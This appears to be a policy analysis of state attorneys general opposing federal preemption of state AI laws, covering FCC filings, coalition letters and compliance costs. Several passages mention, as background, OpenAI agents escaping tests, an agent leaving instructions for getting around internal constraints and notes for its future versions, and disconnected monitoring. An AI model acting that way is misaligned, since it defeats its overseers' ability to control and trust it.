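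The states cite a 2008 decision about San Diego County, in which the federal appeals court for the western states held that a local rule cannot be overridden just because it might prohibit telecommunications service. INCOMPAS instead cites a 2018 FCC order on small mobile antennas, which treated excessive fees and long delays as effective prohibitions. The same court upheld most of that order in 2020. INCOMPAS argues that if an inflated permit fee can count as a prohibition, so can a state AI rule that makes fraud-detection software too expensive for a carrier to use.

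That reasoning is sound, but INCOMPAS had almost no evidence that it applied in practice. It wrote about conditions that states "might" attach to fibre permits and burdens that could follow "if enacted". The laws it named included one in Texas that set up an advisory council and one in New York City that requires audits of hiring software. It did document permit delays, including an average of nine months in Los Angeles and almost three years in Inglewood, but it did not blame an AI law for any of them.

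INCOMPAS's best example was Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which required extensive documentation for "high-risk" systems. INCOMPAS thought the definition of that term was broad enough to cover a carrier's fraud-detection tools. But the Act had not taken effect when INCOMPAS wrote, so no carrier could show any loss from it.

Crenshaw (2025), writing for the Chamber of Commerce in November, also used Colorado as an example, citing an estimate that in 2030 the Act would cost the state $5.5 billion in GDP from technology development and $7 billion in output from businesses using AI. Even if those figures are right, they measure effects on Colorado's economy, not on its telephone service.

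Crenshaw asked the FCC to preempt such laws because they frustrate "the federal government's core objective" of deploying advanced technology. In the Chamber's December comment on wireless networks, Crenshaw (2025) instead cited the FCC's "statutory obligation" regarding laws that inhibit telecommunications service. The later argument is legally stronger because an agency gets its powers from statutes, not from the administration's objectives, but he offered no new evidence for it.

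CTIA's case had the same weakness. Telecompetitor's *Local AI regulation enters into debate over reducing barriers to wireless infrastructure* reports that CTIA called AI "integral" to good wireless service and warned that bills in state legislatures could create a patchwork of laws, but a bill that has not passed does not inhibit anyone. The CPAC Foundation suggested that compulsory AI studies, audits and disclosures can work as indirect moratoria. That could be true of an audit that a carrier must finish before switching on a new system, but a disclosure filed afterwards does not delay the system.

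Associations of cities, counties and mayors answered most of these examples well. They told the FCC that a law covering banks, hospitals and shops does not become telecommunications regulation "merely because telecommunications providers also use AI", as Telecompetitor quotes them. This slightly overstates the point, because section 253 covers any legal requirement with a prohibitive effect, including a general one, though a general law is much less likely to have that effect.

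Section 332(c)(7), which the FCC cited only for wireless networks, is an even worse fit. It limits state and local control over the "placement, construction, and modification" of wireless facilities, such as the power to refuse permission for a mast. In the January filing, the state attorneys general call stretching it to cover AI a "blatantly unlawful expansion" of the FCC's authority. They seem right, since a rule about what software may do doesn't control where or how wireless facilities are built.

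Section 253 also has an exception for competitively neutral state rules that are necessary to protect public safety or consumers' rights. The states call this exception inadequate, even though many state AI laws have those aims, because it would make them justify their laws one by one. Relying on it would also have suggested that section 253 applies to AI laws. It would still be a useful fallback in court.

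### Did Congress speak clearly enough?

The states say that even if section 253 could be read to cover AI laws, courts should not read it that way unless Congress was "unmistakably clear". The phrase comes from *Gregory v. Ashcroft* (1991), in which the Supreme Court let Missouri require its judges to retire at 70 despite a federal law against age discrimination. The states also cite the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. The Court applied it in 2022 to block a federal rule that would have made large employers require vaccination or regular testing for Covid-19.

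*Nixon v. Missouri Municipal League* (2004) may be more useful to the states because it interprets section 253 itself. Missouri had barred its cities from selling telecommunications service, and the cities argued that section 253 protects the ability of "any entity" to do so. The Supreme Court held that those words were not clear enough to override a state's control of its own cities. Section 253 never mentions AI, so by the same reasoning it is a poor basis for displacing hundreds of state laws.

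However, both Missouri cases concerned how a state runs its own government, while most AI laws regulate private companies. The major questions doctrine is a better argument for protecting those laws. It would be a serious obstacle to an FCC ruling against a whole category of state AI laws, but it would do little to stop an order against one state that had banned AI spam filters on phone networks.

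INCOMPAS replies that the plain meaning of section 253 is broad enough. It has to rely on plain meaning because in *Loper Bright* (2024) the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes. INCOMPAS acknowledges that the appeals court relied partly on such deference when it upheld the antenna order, so the FCC's best precedent is now weaker.

### Did the FCC give proper notice?

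Federal law requires an agency to describe a proposed rule in enough detail for the public to comment on it usefully. The states object that the FCC did not define AI, name any state law it might preempt, or identify any harm to telecommunications.

The rest of the wireless notice strengthens this objection. The FCC listed specific local charges, such as $6,994 for an application in San Francisco and $17,500 for a new tower in Grant County, New Mexico, and asked whether to preempt them, but its passage on AI named no state laws. INCOMPAS partly conceded the point when it urged the FCC to collect specific examples "to build a comprehensive record".

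The state attorneys general also mocked the FCC's request for legal theories as an attempt to "crowdsource legal authority". But agencies routinely ask for comments on their own powers, so the request is not an admission that the FCC lacks them.

If the FCC used these notices as the basis for a final rule on state AI laws, a court would probably strike the rule down. But the FCC could fix the problem by publishing a new notice that defined AI and named the laws it meant to preempt, so the objection would only delay preemption.

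### The disciplined lawyer and the Tenth Amendment

One of the states' examples is a lawyer who electronically files a brief full of citations that an AI system invented. State courts can punish lawyers for this. The states argue that if the FCC could preempt state oversight of everything that involves AI, it could stop a court from doing so, which would be "passing strange and unconstitutional".

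The example shows how loosely the FCC had worded paragraph 53, because a court rule against invented citations does "govern" a use of AI. But it works better as ridicule than as a test of what the FCC was likely to do. To override the rule, the FCC would still have to find that it prohibited telecommunications service, which it obviously does not. No supporter had asked for anything like this, and INCOMPAS wrote that states could go on regulating AI in other contexts.

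The states tie their argument to the Tenth Amendment. This is the weakest part of the filings if it is treated as a separate ground for defeating the FCC. Congress can displace state regulation of private companies, so if it had given the FCC power over AI developers, the amendment would not protect a state chatbot law. The amendment matters more where a state is governing its own courts or officials, as in the lawyer's case. The states mostly make the better argument, that the amendment is a reason to read section 253 narrowly.

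The states also worry that companies could cite their use of AI as a defence when a state sues them for deceiving consumers. This concern is more realistic than the example of the lawyer, since attorneys general often bring such cases.

### The request that the FCC stand down

The state attorneys general asked the FCC to "stand down and allow Congress to first decide what, if any" preemption of state AI laws is appropriate. In a footnote, they offered their 2023 comment, which proposed federal rules that states could help enforce, as one approach Congress might take.

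With the phrase "what, if any," the attorneys general conceded that the decision belongs to Congress and that Congress might choose some preemption, which they would try to rule out in September 2026. They gave up little by conceding this, because Congress has the power whether or not they admit it. But the concession meant that winning at the FCC would only send the dispute back to Congress.

As a similar fallback, INCOMPAS wanted the FCC to recommend that Congress pass targeted legislation if the agency found its own powers insufficient. The two sides disagreed about what Congress should do, but neither was confident that the FCC could settle the matter alone.

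### What has happened since

The FCC does not appear to have preempted any state AI law by December 2026. In late November, Broadband Breakfast listed the year's main attempts to override state AI laws as the executive order, a White House framework and a proposed statement from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), not the FCC. No court has ruled on the states' arguments.

The FCC could still act through its network-building proceedings. According to Law360's *Cable Biz Insists FCC Can Preempt Broadband Rate Regs*, a cable industry group argued that when the FCC issues new rules to speed up construction, it could go beyond permits and fees and stop states from regulating broadband prices.

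On 20 March 2026 the White House published recommendations that Congress enact a "minimally burdensome national standard". The states had told the FCC roughly the same thing about who should decide, namely Congress, though they would not have liked the recommendation itself.

The FTC tried a different theory when it voted 2 to 0 on 1 July to seek comment on a policy statement. Under that statement, a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The privacy group EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. EPIC (2026) says the group had already made a similar argument to the FCC in both network proceedings. A policy statement carries less legal weight than a formal regulation, so a state could probably resist it more easily in court.

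The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", Broadband Breakfast reported.

Federal pressure may therefore have helped to weaken a state law that no agency or court had preempted. It is hard to say how much, because Polis had expressed doubts about the original Act when he signed it. The change also removed the best example that INCOMPAS and the Chamber had given the FCC, so supporters of FCC preemption now need a new one.

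## How does the September 2026 demand differ from the earlier ones?

In 2025, attorneys general asked Congress not to ban state AI laws, and that winter they asked the FCC not to override them. In September 2026 they asked Congress to pass its own AI law, provided it didn't preempt theirs. Parts of that demand date back to 2023, so it is only partly new. The bigger change is that almost no Republicans signed this time.

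| | May 2025 letter | November 2025 letter | December 2025 FCC filing | January 2026 FCC filing | September 2026 letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 16 May 2025 | 25 November 2025 | 17 December 2025 | 15 January 2026 | 23 September 2026 |
| Addressee | Leaders of Congress | Leaders of Congress | FCC, wireline inquiry | FCC, wireless rulemaking | Leaders of Congress |
| Threat answered | Ten-year moratorium in the budget bill | Possible ban in the defence bill | FCC ruling against state AI laws | FCC rule against state AI laws | AI agents escaping tests; no particular bill |
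| Main request | Reject the moratorium | Reject the moratorium | Stand down | Stand down | Regulate AI development at once |
| Harms named | Deepfakes, rent-setting software, spam calls | Scams, delusional chatbot outputs, harm to children | Deepfakes, scams, rent-setting software | Same as December | Hacking by agents; threats to finance, infrastructure and national security; superintelligence |
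| Federal regulation | Willing to work on it | Willing to work on it | 2023 proposal offered in a footnote | Same as December | Demanded |
| Preemption | Opposed with nothing in place of state law | "Broad" preemption opposed | Congress should decide first | Same as December | Congress should prohibit it |
| Signatories | 40 | 36 | 23 | 19 | 26 |
| Republicans among them | 15 | 11 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

### From blocking a ban to asking for a law

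In 2025 the attorneys general opposed federal bans on state AI laws, which was fairly easy to do successfully because they only needed Congress not to pass them. The Senate struck the first ban, and congressional leaders left the second out of the defence bill. In September 2026 the attorneys general asked for a new law, which is much harder to get because it needs a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and the signature of a president who wants a single federal standard.

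Asking Congress for an AI bill is also riskier, because supporters of preemption could attach their own clause to any such bill that starts to advance. The attorneys general had spent 2025 trying to keep such clauses out of a budget bill and a defence bill, and they were now requesting a bill that would be the most natural place for one. Their demand for a prohibition on preemption serves partly to protect against this risk, which the rest of the letter creates.

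The state attorneys general's position on who should decide on preemption did not change much. In both FCC filings, they asked the agency to let Congress "first decide what, if any" preemption was appropriate. In the September letter, eight months after the second filing, they told Congress what to decide. Of the 26 jurisdictions behind the letter, 22 had joined at least one of the filings; the exceptions are New York, Oklahoma, Virginia and American Samoa.

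The attorneys general also gave up some flexibility. In November 2025 they objected to "broad" preemption, so they might have accepted a narrow clause, such as one letting developers file a single federal incident report instead of separate reports to California, New York and Illinois. The flat prohibition they demanded in September would rule out that clause.

### From rents and robocalls to national security

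The first four documents mostly describe harms to individual consumers. The FCC filings list state laws on deepfakes, explicit images, AI disclosures, rent-setting, scams, fake endorsements and automated decisions. This list closely matches, in a different order, the one that the National Association of Attorneys General published with the November letter. Neither filing lists California's law on catastrophic risks from frontier models, enacted in September 2025. The states may have left it out for tactical reasons, since the FCC's chair had singled out California's rules and it was easier to show that a law on rents is unrelated to telephones.

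The filings also describe AI as ordinary. In January 2026, the state attorneys general called it a form of software, and a footnote traces it back to IBM's chess-playing computer of the 1990s. All 18 states with Democratic attorneys general that joined that filing later signed the September letter about preventing "harmful superintelligence". The two descriptions are compatible, because the filings cover everything anyone might call AI, while the September letter, according to Connecticut Daily Intel, asks for safety rules for the most advanced systems. Still, the tone changed sharply in eight months, probably because of the summer's incidents.

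National security had previously been an argument used by supporters of the moratorium on state AI regulation. KSL's *AI regulation ban meets opposition from state attorneys general* reported in May 2025 that Google called the moratorium "an important first step to both protect national security" and keep America's lead in AI. The attorneys general had no real answer at the time. They conceded that national security was a federal responsibility and defended laws that had little to do with it.

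In September 2026 the attorneys general themselves cited national security as a reason for Congress to regulate. This considerably strengthens the case for a federal law, since no state can negotiate with China over the pace of AI development or protect the whole banking system. It does much less to support the other half of the demand, which is to keep state rules in place. If the danger is an agent that can break into a power company anywhere in the country, a member of Congress could reasonably conclude that one federal regulator should handle it and that state rules would get in the way.

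Arguing for the letter, Minnesota Attorney General Keith Ellison pointed out that the government regulates "everything from aircraft to aspirin" to protect public health, and he wanted Congress to treat AI the same way. But in both of his examples, federal regulation preempts a good deal of state law. Federal law bars states from adding their own requirements for non-prescription drugs such as aspirin, although it still allows product-liability suits. Several federal appeals courts have also held that states cannot set their own standards for aviation safety.

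The 2025 letters contain better evidence for keeping state laws. State laws that ban sexual deepfakes or stop landlords from sharing rent-setting software address harms that a federal office for testing frontier models would probably never examine. The incidents in the September letter show why companies need outside supervision, but they do little to show why fifty states should keep their own laws. The attorneys general cited the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, which are more relevant to escaped agents, but most of the signatories' states have no such law. A congressional aide who read only this letter would not learn how many other state laws preemption could displace.

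### How much of the demand was new?

Attorneys general had asked for state enforcement of a federal AI law before September 2026. They raised it with the Commerce Department in 2023, with Congress in May 2025 and, in a footnote, with the FCC that winter.

The attorneys general had supported federal rules before, too. In November 2025, the coalition stressed that AI's risks called for "thoughtful federal regulation" as well as quick action by states, according to Mondaq's *Bipartisan AGs Urge Congress to Shut Down Federal AI Preemption*. Rob Bonta of California had also asked for a federal floor that states could exceed. Such a floor would give states most of what they would get from a non-preemption clause.

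In September 2026, the attorneys general wanted a federal law more urgently than before, and they wanted a different kind of law. MLex quotes the November letter as offering help "if Congress is serious" about AI, which suggests they expected little to happen. Ten months later, they wanted Congress to act immediately. The framework they proposed in 2023 would have set rules according to how people use AI. The September proposals on testing, incident response and the pace of development are aimed at the companies that build the most powerful models, regardless of how customers use them.

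The prohibition on preemption is the other new part, at least as a joint demand. Bonta had asked for something similar on his own, but the 2025 coalitions had opposed particular attempts at preemption without asking Congress to rule it out. Dan Rayfield's statement shows how directly the new demand grew out of that opposition. In November 2025 the attorneys general had complained that a moratorium would be "tying states' hands". Nguyen reported that Rayfield now wanted Congress to set safety standards without "tying the hands of states".

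### Who signed

The totals of 40, 36, 23, 19 and 26 signatories mix letters to Congress with FCC filings, so their apparent decline and partial recovery can mislead. An FCC filing is a legal argument to an agency, and fewer offices joined the filings than signed the letters. A missing name on a filing means little, since New York signed neither even though Letitia James helped lead the November 2025 letter and led the one in September 2026. A fairer comparison uses only the three letters, which had 40, 36 and 26 signatories.

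James's office was one of many that kept signing. Sixteen states signed all four documents from November 2025 onwards, and all 16 had Democratic attorneys general in September 2026. Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee was the only Republican to sign all of the first four documents, but he did not sign the fifth.

Cohen Seglias counted 11 Republicans among the signatories of the November letter. They were from Idaho, Indiana, Kansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Hampshire, Ohio, Pennsylvania, South Carolina, Tennessee and Utah. On its page for the letter, the National Association of Attorneys General (2025) lists one signatory as "NE", the abbreviation for Nebraska, but its press release names Nevada. Nebraska's attorney general is a Republican and Nevada's is a Democrat, so this error would raise the Republican total to 12, while the count of 11 fits Nevada.

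None of those 11 states signed in September 2026, and neither did the Northern Mariana Islands or the US Virgin Islands, for a loss of 13 signatories. Colorado, Oklahoma and Virginia joined, which brings the total to the 26 jurisdictions that the Illinois Attorney General lists. All 22 Democratic jurisdictions from November signed again.

The attorneys general therefore divided almost entirely by party in September. All 24 Democrats signed, counting the District of Columbia's attorney general, but only one of the 27 Republican state attorneys general did, Gentner Drummond of Oklahoma. The remaining signature was American Samoa's. The signers called themselves a bipartisan coalition, which is true only because of Drummond. He had not signed in November 2025, so no Republican state attorney general who signed then signed again in September.

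Virginia's signatory changed from a Republican to a Democrat through an election, without any attorney general changing his mind. KSL named Virginia among the states whose Republican attorneys general signed in May 2025, along with Ohio, Tennessee, Arkansas and Utah. The Republican, Jason Miyares, lost the November 2025 election to Jay Jones, a Democrat, who took office in January 2026 and signed in September. Colorado returned in September under the same attorney general, Phil Weiser. He had helped lead the May 2025 letter but didn't sign the November one, when he wrote separately that the best federal framework would preempt state authority "in most areas".

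Election results explain little of the wider decline in Republican signers. At least six of the 11 Republicans who signed in November 2025 were still in office in summer 2026: Raúl Labrador of Idaho, Todd Rokita of Indiana, Kris Kobach of Kansas, Dave Sunday of Pennsylvania, Alan Wilson of South Carolina and Derek Brown of Utah. All six signed a different AI letter that August.

### The Republican letter to OpenAI

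On 3 August 2026, Brenna Bird of Iowa and 14 other attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the Hugging Face attack. All 15 were Republicans, according to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*. The other signatories were the six Republicans from the November letter and the attorneys general of Alabama, Arkansas, Florida, Missouri, Montana, Nebraska, Oklahoma and Texas.

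The letter, which the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) issued on its own letterhead, is in some ways tougher on OpenAI than the September one. The attorneys general told the company to preserve 11 categories of material, from records of the attack to any notes its agents had left for future versions of themselves. They warned that it could face court penalties for lost evidence if a lawsuit followed. They also told it to stop tests that prompt models to carry out complex hacking until it could show it was able to run them safely, and demanded that it not punish employees who reported unlawful or harmful conduct.

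Bird and her colleagues relied on much the same facts as the 26 attorneys general did seven weeks later. They also cited warning signs from press reports: an agent had left instructions for getting around OpenAI's internal constraints, and monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. Bird accused the company of having "downplayed the severity of this breach" (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026), which is also one of the main complaints in the September letter.

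The two groups wanted different remedies. In Bird's letter, the Republicans wrote that OpenAI may have violated existing state and federal law, including consumer protection and data privacy statutes, and that they would "take all steps necessary" to protect their states. The letter does not ask Congress for anything or mention preemption. James and her colleagues also mentioned existing state laws, but argued that federal oversight was urgently needed as well.

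Some of the Republicans followed up with legal action. On 24 August Steve Marshall of Alabama announced a subpoena to OpenAI, according to the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026). Six of the eight states that sued OpenAI in October had signed Bird's letter: Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana and Nebraska. Of the other two, Arizona had signed only the September letter and West Virginia had signed neither.

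A federal law that displaced state consumer-protection claims against AI companies could end these Republicans' lawsuits. They may trust Congress to preempt only laws written specifically for AI, but they have a clear interest in how any preemption clause is worded, whether or not they sign letters about it.

Only Oklahoma signed both letters, so 40 jurisdictions signed at least one, the same number that signed in May 2025. Concern about AI among attorneys general was at least as widespread as before, but they no longer expressed it in one letter with one set of demands.

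### Why the Republicans did not sign in September

None of the 11 Republicans who signed the November letter appears to have explained publicly why they did not sign the September one, so any explanation is partly guesswork.

The September letter asks for much more. An attorney general could oppose the moratorium simply by believing that Congress should leave state laws alone, but signing in September also meant supporting federal oversight of safety testing, government-led investigations and international cooperation to pace AI development. Labrador had objected in 2025 to the federal government telling states what they could do, so the prohibition on preemption should have appealed to him, but a new federal regulator probably would not have.

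People with a wider range of views about AI could also agree with the 2025 letters. *TN Attorney General Co-Leads Bipartisan Letter to Congress Opposing Budget Amendment* (2025), from the Tennessee Attorney General's Office, quotes Skrmetti as saying that state and federal efforts together had been "barely enough to protect consumers from Big Tech". A Republican who distrusts large technology companies can agree with that without sharing the view, held by a researcher quoted in the September letter, that AI might kill everyone.

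Who organised the letter could matter nearly as much. Two Republicans, Skrmetti and New Hampshire's John Formella, were among the four leaders in May 2025, and two Republican offices, New Hampshire and Utah, were among the four in November. James, who had sued Donald Trump for fraud in 2022, led the September letter. NAAG's rules of May 2026 require a letter to have at least two Republican sponsors. The September letter had only one Republican signature, so James almost certainly organised it outside NAAG. In that case, the rule giving every attorney general at least ten business days to sign would not have applied, and some Republicans may have had little time to consider the letter or may not have been invited to sign it. If all 11 had signed again, the total would have been 37, enough for NAAG's letterhead.

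Loyalty to the president is another plausible explanation, though only a partial one. His administration had rejected calls for federal AI regulation, and the midterm elections were six weeks away. Connecticut's William Tong attacked Trump when he announced the letter, which suggests that some Democrats meant to use it against him. But Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025) reported that 11 Republicans signed a letter opposing the second attempt at a ban a week after Trump called for it. The FCC filings fit the explanation better, since only two Republicans, and then one, told an agency led by Trump's appointee that it was exceeding its powers.

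A fourth possibility is that Republicans have come to support preemption. There is little evidence for this, and the August letter and the October lawsuits count somewhat against it, because attorneys general who rely this heavily on state law have good reason to protect it. But the letter and lawsuits don't rule it out, since an attorney general could want to sue OpenAI for deceiving customers and still be happy for Congress to take over regulating frontier models.

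The letter's content and leadership probably explain most of the decline. Bird's letter supports this explanation, since it shows that Republicans were willing to act on the same incident when a Republican led the effort and the remedy was enforcement. The explanation is weakest for Louisiana, Mississippi, New Hampshire, Ohio and Tennessee, which signed neither letter in 2026. Two of those states had helped lead the campaign against the moratorium, which makes their absence harder to explain.

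### Other coalition letters since the FCC filings

Attorneys general from both parties still sign letters together on other subjects. On 29 September 2026, six days after the AI letter, 45 of them urged Congress to support funding for the Supreme Court's security. On 4 November, 45 signed a NAAG letter pressing Congress to protect children online. There are only 24 Democratic attorneys general and five from the territories, so at least 16 Republicans from the states must have signed each letter.

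The November 2026 letter weakens the argument that Republicans will not ask a Republican Congress to act on technology, because large numbers of them do so when the subject is children. However, NAAG's headline for the letter mentions neither AI nor preemption, so the 45 signatures should not be added to the 26 as support for a prohibition.

Child safety has attracted broad support throughout the dispute. In December 2025, Tong and 41 other attorneys general wrote to AI companies about users' harmful conversations with chatbots. Six more attorneys general signed this letter than had signed the one against the moratorium a few weeks earlier. Inside Investigator's *Tong, 41 other AGs turn to AI execs* reported that the attorneys general warned that existing criminal law may already apply, since many states make it a crime to encourage someone to break the law or to coerce someone into suicide.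 The article also noted that Trump's executive order on state AI laws made an exception for child-safety protections. A Republican attorney general could therefore defend state child-safety laws, but not state laws on frontier models, without opposing the president's policy.

No coalition of attorneys general seems to have written to Congress about preempting state AI laws between the January filing and the September letter. In those eight months, the White House recommended a national standard, and Obernolte and Trahan released a draft with a three-year ban on some state laws. The attorneys general did not jointly reply to either proposal when it came out, whereas in 2025 they had answered the first moratorium within days of its committee vote and the second before they had seen its text. The September letter raises preemption again, as the last item on a list about runaway AI agents.

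## Should a strong federal AI law leave state laws in place?

In 2025 the attorneys general could object that Congress wanted to override state laws without replacing them. They would lose that argument if Congress passed the strong law they asked for in September 2026. Someone could accept everything they wrote about the Hugging Face attack and still want one set of rules, written by one expert agency. If a strong federal law passed, the case for keeping state laws would depend on what the states would add to it.

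State laws would probably add a lot on subjects such as children's chatbots, hiring and rents, where a state is protecting its own residents from a particular use of AI. They would add much less to federal rules on how companies train and test frontier models, provided the federal rules were at least as strict as the states' and somebody enforced them.

### The case for keeping state laws

"Every state should be able to enact and enforce its own AI regulations," New York's Letitia James said in November 2025, in a Reuters report carried by Carrier Management. The attorneys general have not set out their full reasoning in one place, but they and other defenders of state law rely on four main premises:

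1. States act sooner than Congress.
2. States try different rules, so everyone can learn which ones work.
3. A federal law may turn out to be weak, or nobody may enforce it, and people would then need state law to protect them.
4. More enforcers catch more violations.

The record so far supports the claim about speed. In June 2026, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* reported that states were increasingly regulating AI, six months after the president warned them not to. In *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, Weinberg argues that Congress has passed no comprehensive technology regulation for a generation, only narrow measures such as the one on intimate images.

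But the states' head start stops mattering once Congress has acted, so they need to argue that they would also respond faster to the next problem. A federal law drafted in spring 2025, for example, might well have missed the danger that chatbots pose to children. If Congress let an agency update the rules, and the agency could write a new one within a year, the states would lose much of this advantage, although an agency can also be slow on purpose.

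States have experimented with AI laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares state bills up to June 2026 with European law and companies' voluntary frameworks. It finds that the strictest state bills failed, while more modest ones close to industry practice became law. Ideas also move between states. In July 2025 the Carnegie Endowment described a Republican legislator's bill in Michigan that would have required outside audits of AI developers. A year later Illinois enacted an audit requirement.

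The best reply to the argument for states as laboratories is that AI is a poor subject for this kind of experiment. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) cites two scholars, Cooper and Razis, who like the idea of states as laboratories but think a patchwork of state laws is far from ideal for interstate matters. A frontier developer trains one model and sells it everywhere, so nobody can compare people's safety in Illinois, which will have audits, with their safety in Ohio, which won't. Illinois can still show whether audits are practical and what the auditors find.

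Researchers would learn much more from comparing states' laws on how people use AI than from comparing their laws on frontier transparency. If one state restricts chatbots in therapy and its neighbour does not, researchers can see what happens to patients in each. Hyperdimensional's *What's up with the States?* examines recent state laws of both kinds, covering AI in mental health and frontier transparency.

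The federal government's record so far makes the fear of a weak federal law reasonable. Its framework for testing frontier models is voluntary. The White House finalised the framework in August 2026 but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared the next month. Supporters of preemption can fairly answer that a strong federal law would, by definition, be better than this framework.

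However, a law can be strong on one subject while its preemption clause covers many. Suppose Congress wrote excellent rules for testing frontier models and displaced every state law "related to" AI. States could lose their laws on political deepfakes, even though federal law provides little protection against such deepfakes. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* cites a passage in which the legal scholar David Rubenstein notes that the Federal Election Campaign Act of 1971 mainly deals with campaign finance. Congress could avoid this gap by preempting state law only on subjects that the federal rules cover. The risk of a gap is therefore a very good argument against a broad clause, but a weaker one for prohibiting preemption altogether.

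Having more enforcers makes it more likely that at least one will pursue a violation. If a federal agency has a 30% chance of pursuing a particular violation, two states each have a 20% chance, and all three decide independently, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8), or about 55%. The real gain would be smaller because the three would rely on much the same incident reports and would probably all miss an incident that the developer hid well.

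Having more enforcers also means more officials can ask for drastic remedies. In autumn 2026, Florida's Republican attorney general wanted to stop OpenAI from developing its products until a court found them safe, according to CBS News' *Can states try to regulate AI technology?*. A win for Florida would affect OpenAI's customers in every state.

This premise doesn't require any state AI laws, which is the bigger problem for the coalition. Congress could preempt them all and let 56 attorneys general enforce the federal law.

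### The case for one national standard

In March 2026, the White House wrote that "Congress should preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens," as quoted in Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026). The document is not binding, and *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, by researchers at Georgetown University's CSET, describes it as a list of recommendations to Congress. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had already called for national standards in 2025, Carrier Management reported.

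Their case also has four main premises:

1. Following many sets of rules costs more than following one.
2. State laws can put a company under conflicting duties.
3. One large state can in effect set the rules for everyone.
4. National security is a federal task.

The White House wants a "minimally burdensome" standard, not the strong law that the attorneys general want. But someone who wants strict rules could use the same four premises, perhaps more convincingly, because a strict federal law leaves less for the states to add.

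### The evidence on compliance costs

Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, give some of the largest estimates of economic losses. They started from a study of Colorado's 2024 AI Act and used an economic model to estimate the effect of applying the act's requirements nationwide. Slower investment in AI by small businesses could eliminate 92,000 jobs. If productivity also fell by 1%, as the study predicted for Colorado, the country could lose up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in GDP by 2030.

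But they modelled one strict rule for the whole country, not a patchwork of state laws. If their estimate is right, it is an equally strong argument against a federal law that copies Colorado's. Nobody can check the estimate against actual results, because Colorado repealed the Act before it took effect.

California's figures come from an official assessment of new privacy rules, some of which cover automated decisions. Rinehart (2025) explains the calculation in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* A business would need 120 hours in the first year to assess its risks, which would cost $6,768 at an average of $56.40 an hour. Adapting its software to the rules on automated decisions would take 240 to 360 hours of a programmer's time and cost $21,874 to $32,810.

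The assessment put statewide first-year costs at $207 million for risk assessments, $835 million for automated decisions, and about $2 billion for cybersecurity audits. Most of the expected cost therefore had little to do with AI. The Chamber claims that small businesses in California face nearly $16,000 a year in compliance costs, but that figure also includes privacy and cybersecurity requirements.

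Rinehart suspects that the official figures are too low, partly because small firms would have to hire outside consultants. He also asked three chatbots to estimate the hours needed for the first year of risk assessment. Claude and Grok estimated 400 to 580 hours, while ChatGPT estimated 90 to 250. Chatbots' guesses are weak evidence, especially when they differ this much, and Rinehart calls all the estimates "heroic".

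The App Association (2025), a trade group, cites an EU-funded study in which compliance made up 17.22% of the cost of building a regulated AI system. This figure too measures the cost of regulation in general, not the added cost of rules that differ from place to place, and the study did not measure American state laws. S&P Global quotes someone from the group who wrote that the full economic impact of a patchwork "remains uncertain".

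Nobody seems to have measured the most useful figure, which is the difference between what a company pays to follow all the state laws that apply to it and what it would pay to follow one equally strict federal law. Hyperdimensional, whose author takes the problem of a patchwork of state laws seriously, called its size "unresolved" in 2025.

For the frontier AI laws, the difference is probably small. The Carnegie Endowment found that New York's RAISE Act "harmonizes directly" with California's law. Center for Data Innovation's *New York's AI Safety Law Claims National Alignment but Delivers Fragmentation* (2026) replies that "alignment is not the same as unity", since developers must still make duplicate filings and meet slightly different reporting duties. That is true, but sending a second state much the same incident report takes little work compared with investigating the incident.

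A Biden administration proposal to require quarterly reports from developers of advanced AI gives a rough idea of compliance costs. Officials estimated that the reports would take 5,000 hours of work a year across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Trade groups told the government this was much too low, and Rinehart mentions one critic who put the cost at up to $815,500 a year. Even that is 0.16% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, the level above which Illinois requires audits. Weinberg seems to be right that the cost of monitoring different state rules is "a rounding error" for the frontier companies.

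Small companies have a better complaint. Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in startups, argues in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that these companies can't easily keep a product out of one state or pass the costs on to customers. Crenshaw and Richards cite figures in which 65% of small businesses were concerned about rising costs from conflicting AI laws, and a third said they would scale down their use of AI if they had to comply with rules like those in Colorado and California. These figures reflect what owners expected, not what the laws cost them. Even if the expectations are accurate, the complaint doesn't by itself require preemption, because states could exempt small firms, as Illinois does from its audits.

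### Conflicting duties, large states and national security

Two state laws conflict in the strict sense if a company cannot obey one without breaking the other. Critics of the patchwork of state laws do not appear to have produced a clear example involving two AI laws. The closest example is a conflict between states and the federal government. In July 2026 the FTC warned that companies risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" AI outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. A company could face a state penalty for leaving the outputs alone and a federal penalty for changing them.

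However, the FTC would have created that conflict itself. It singled out Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which the state had already repealed, according to Sequeira (2026) in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

State laws could still conflict. One state might require a chatbot company to keep its conversations with teenagers so that investigators can read them, while another might require it to delete them within a week. The company could apply each state's rule to users in that state, but only if it knew where each user was. Congress would be the right body to settle such a conflict, and it could do so without displacing any other state laws.

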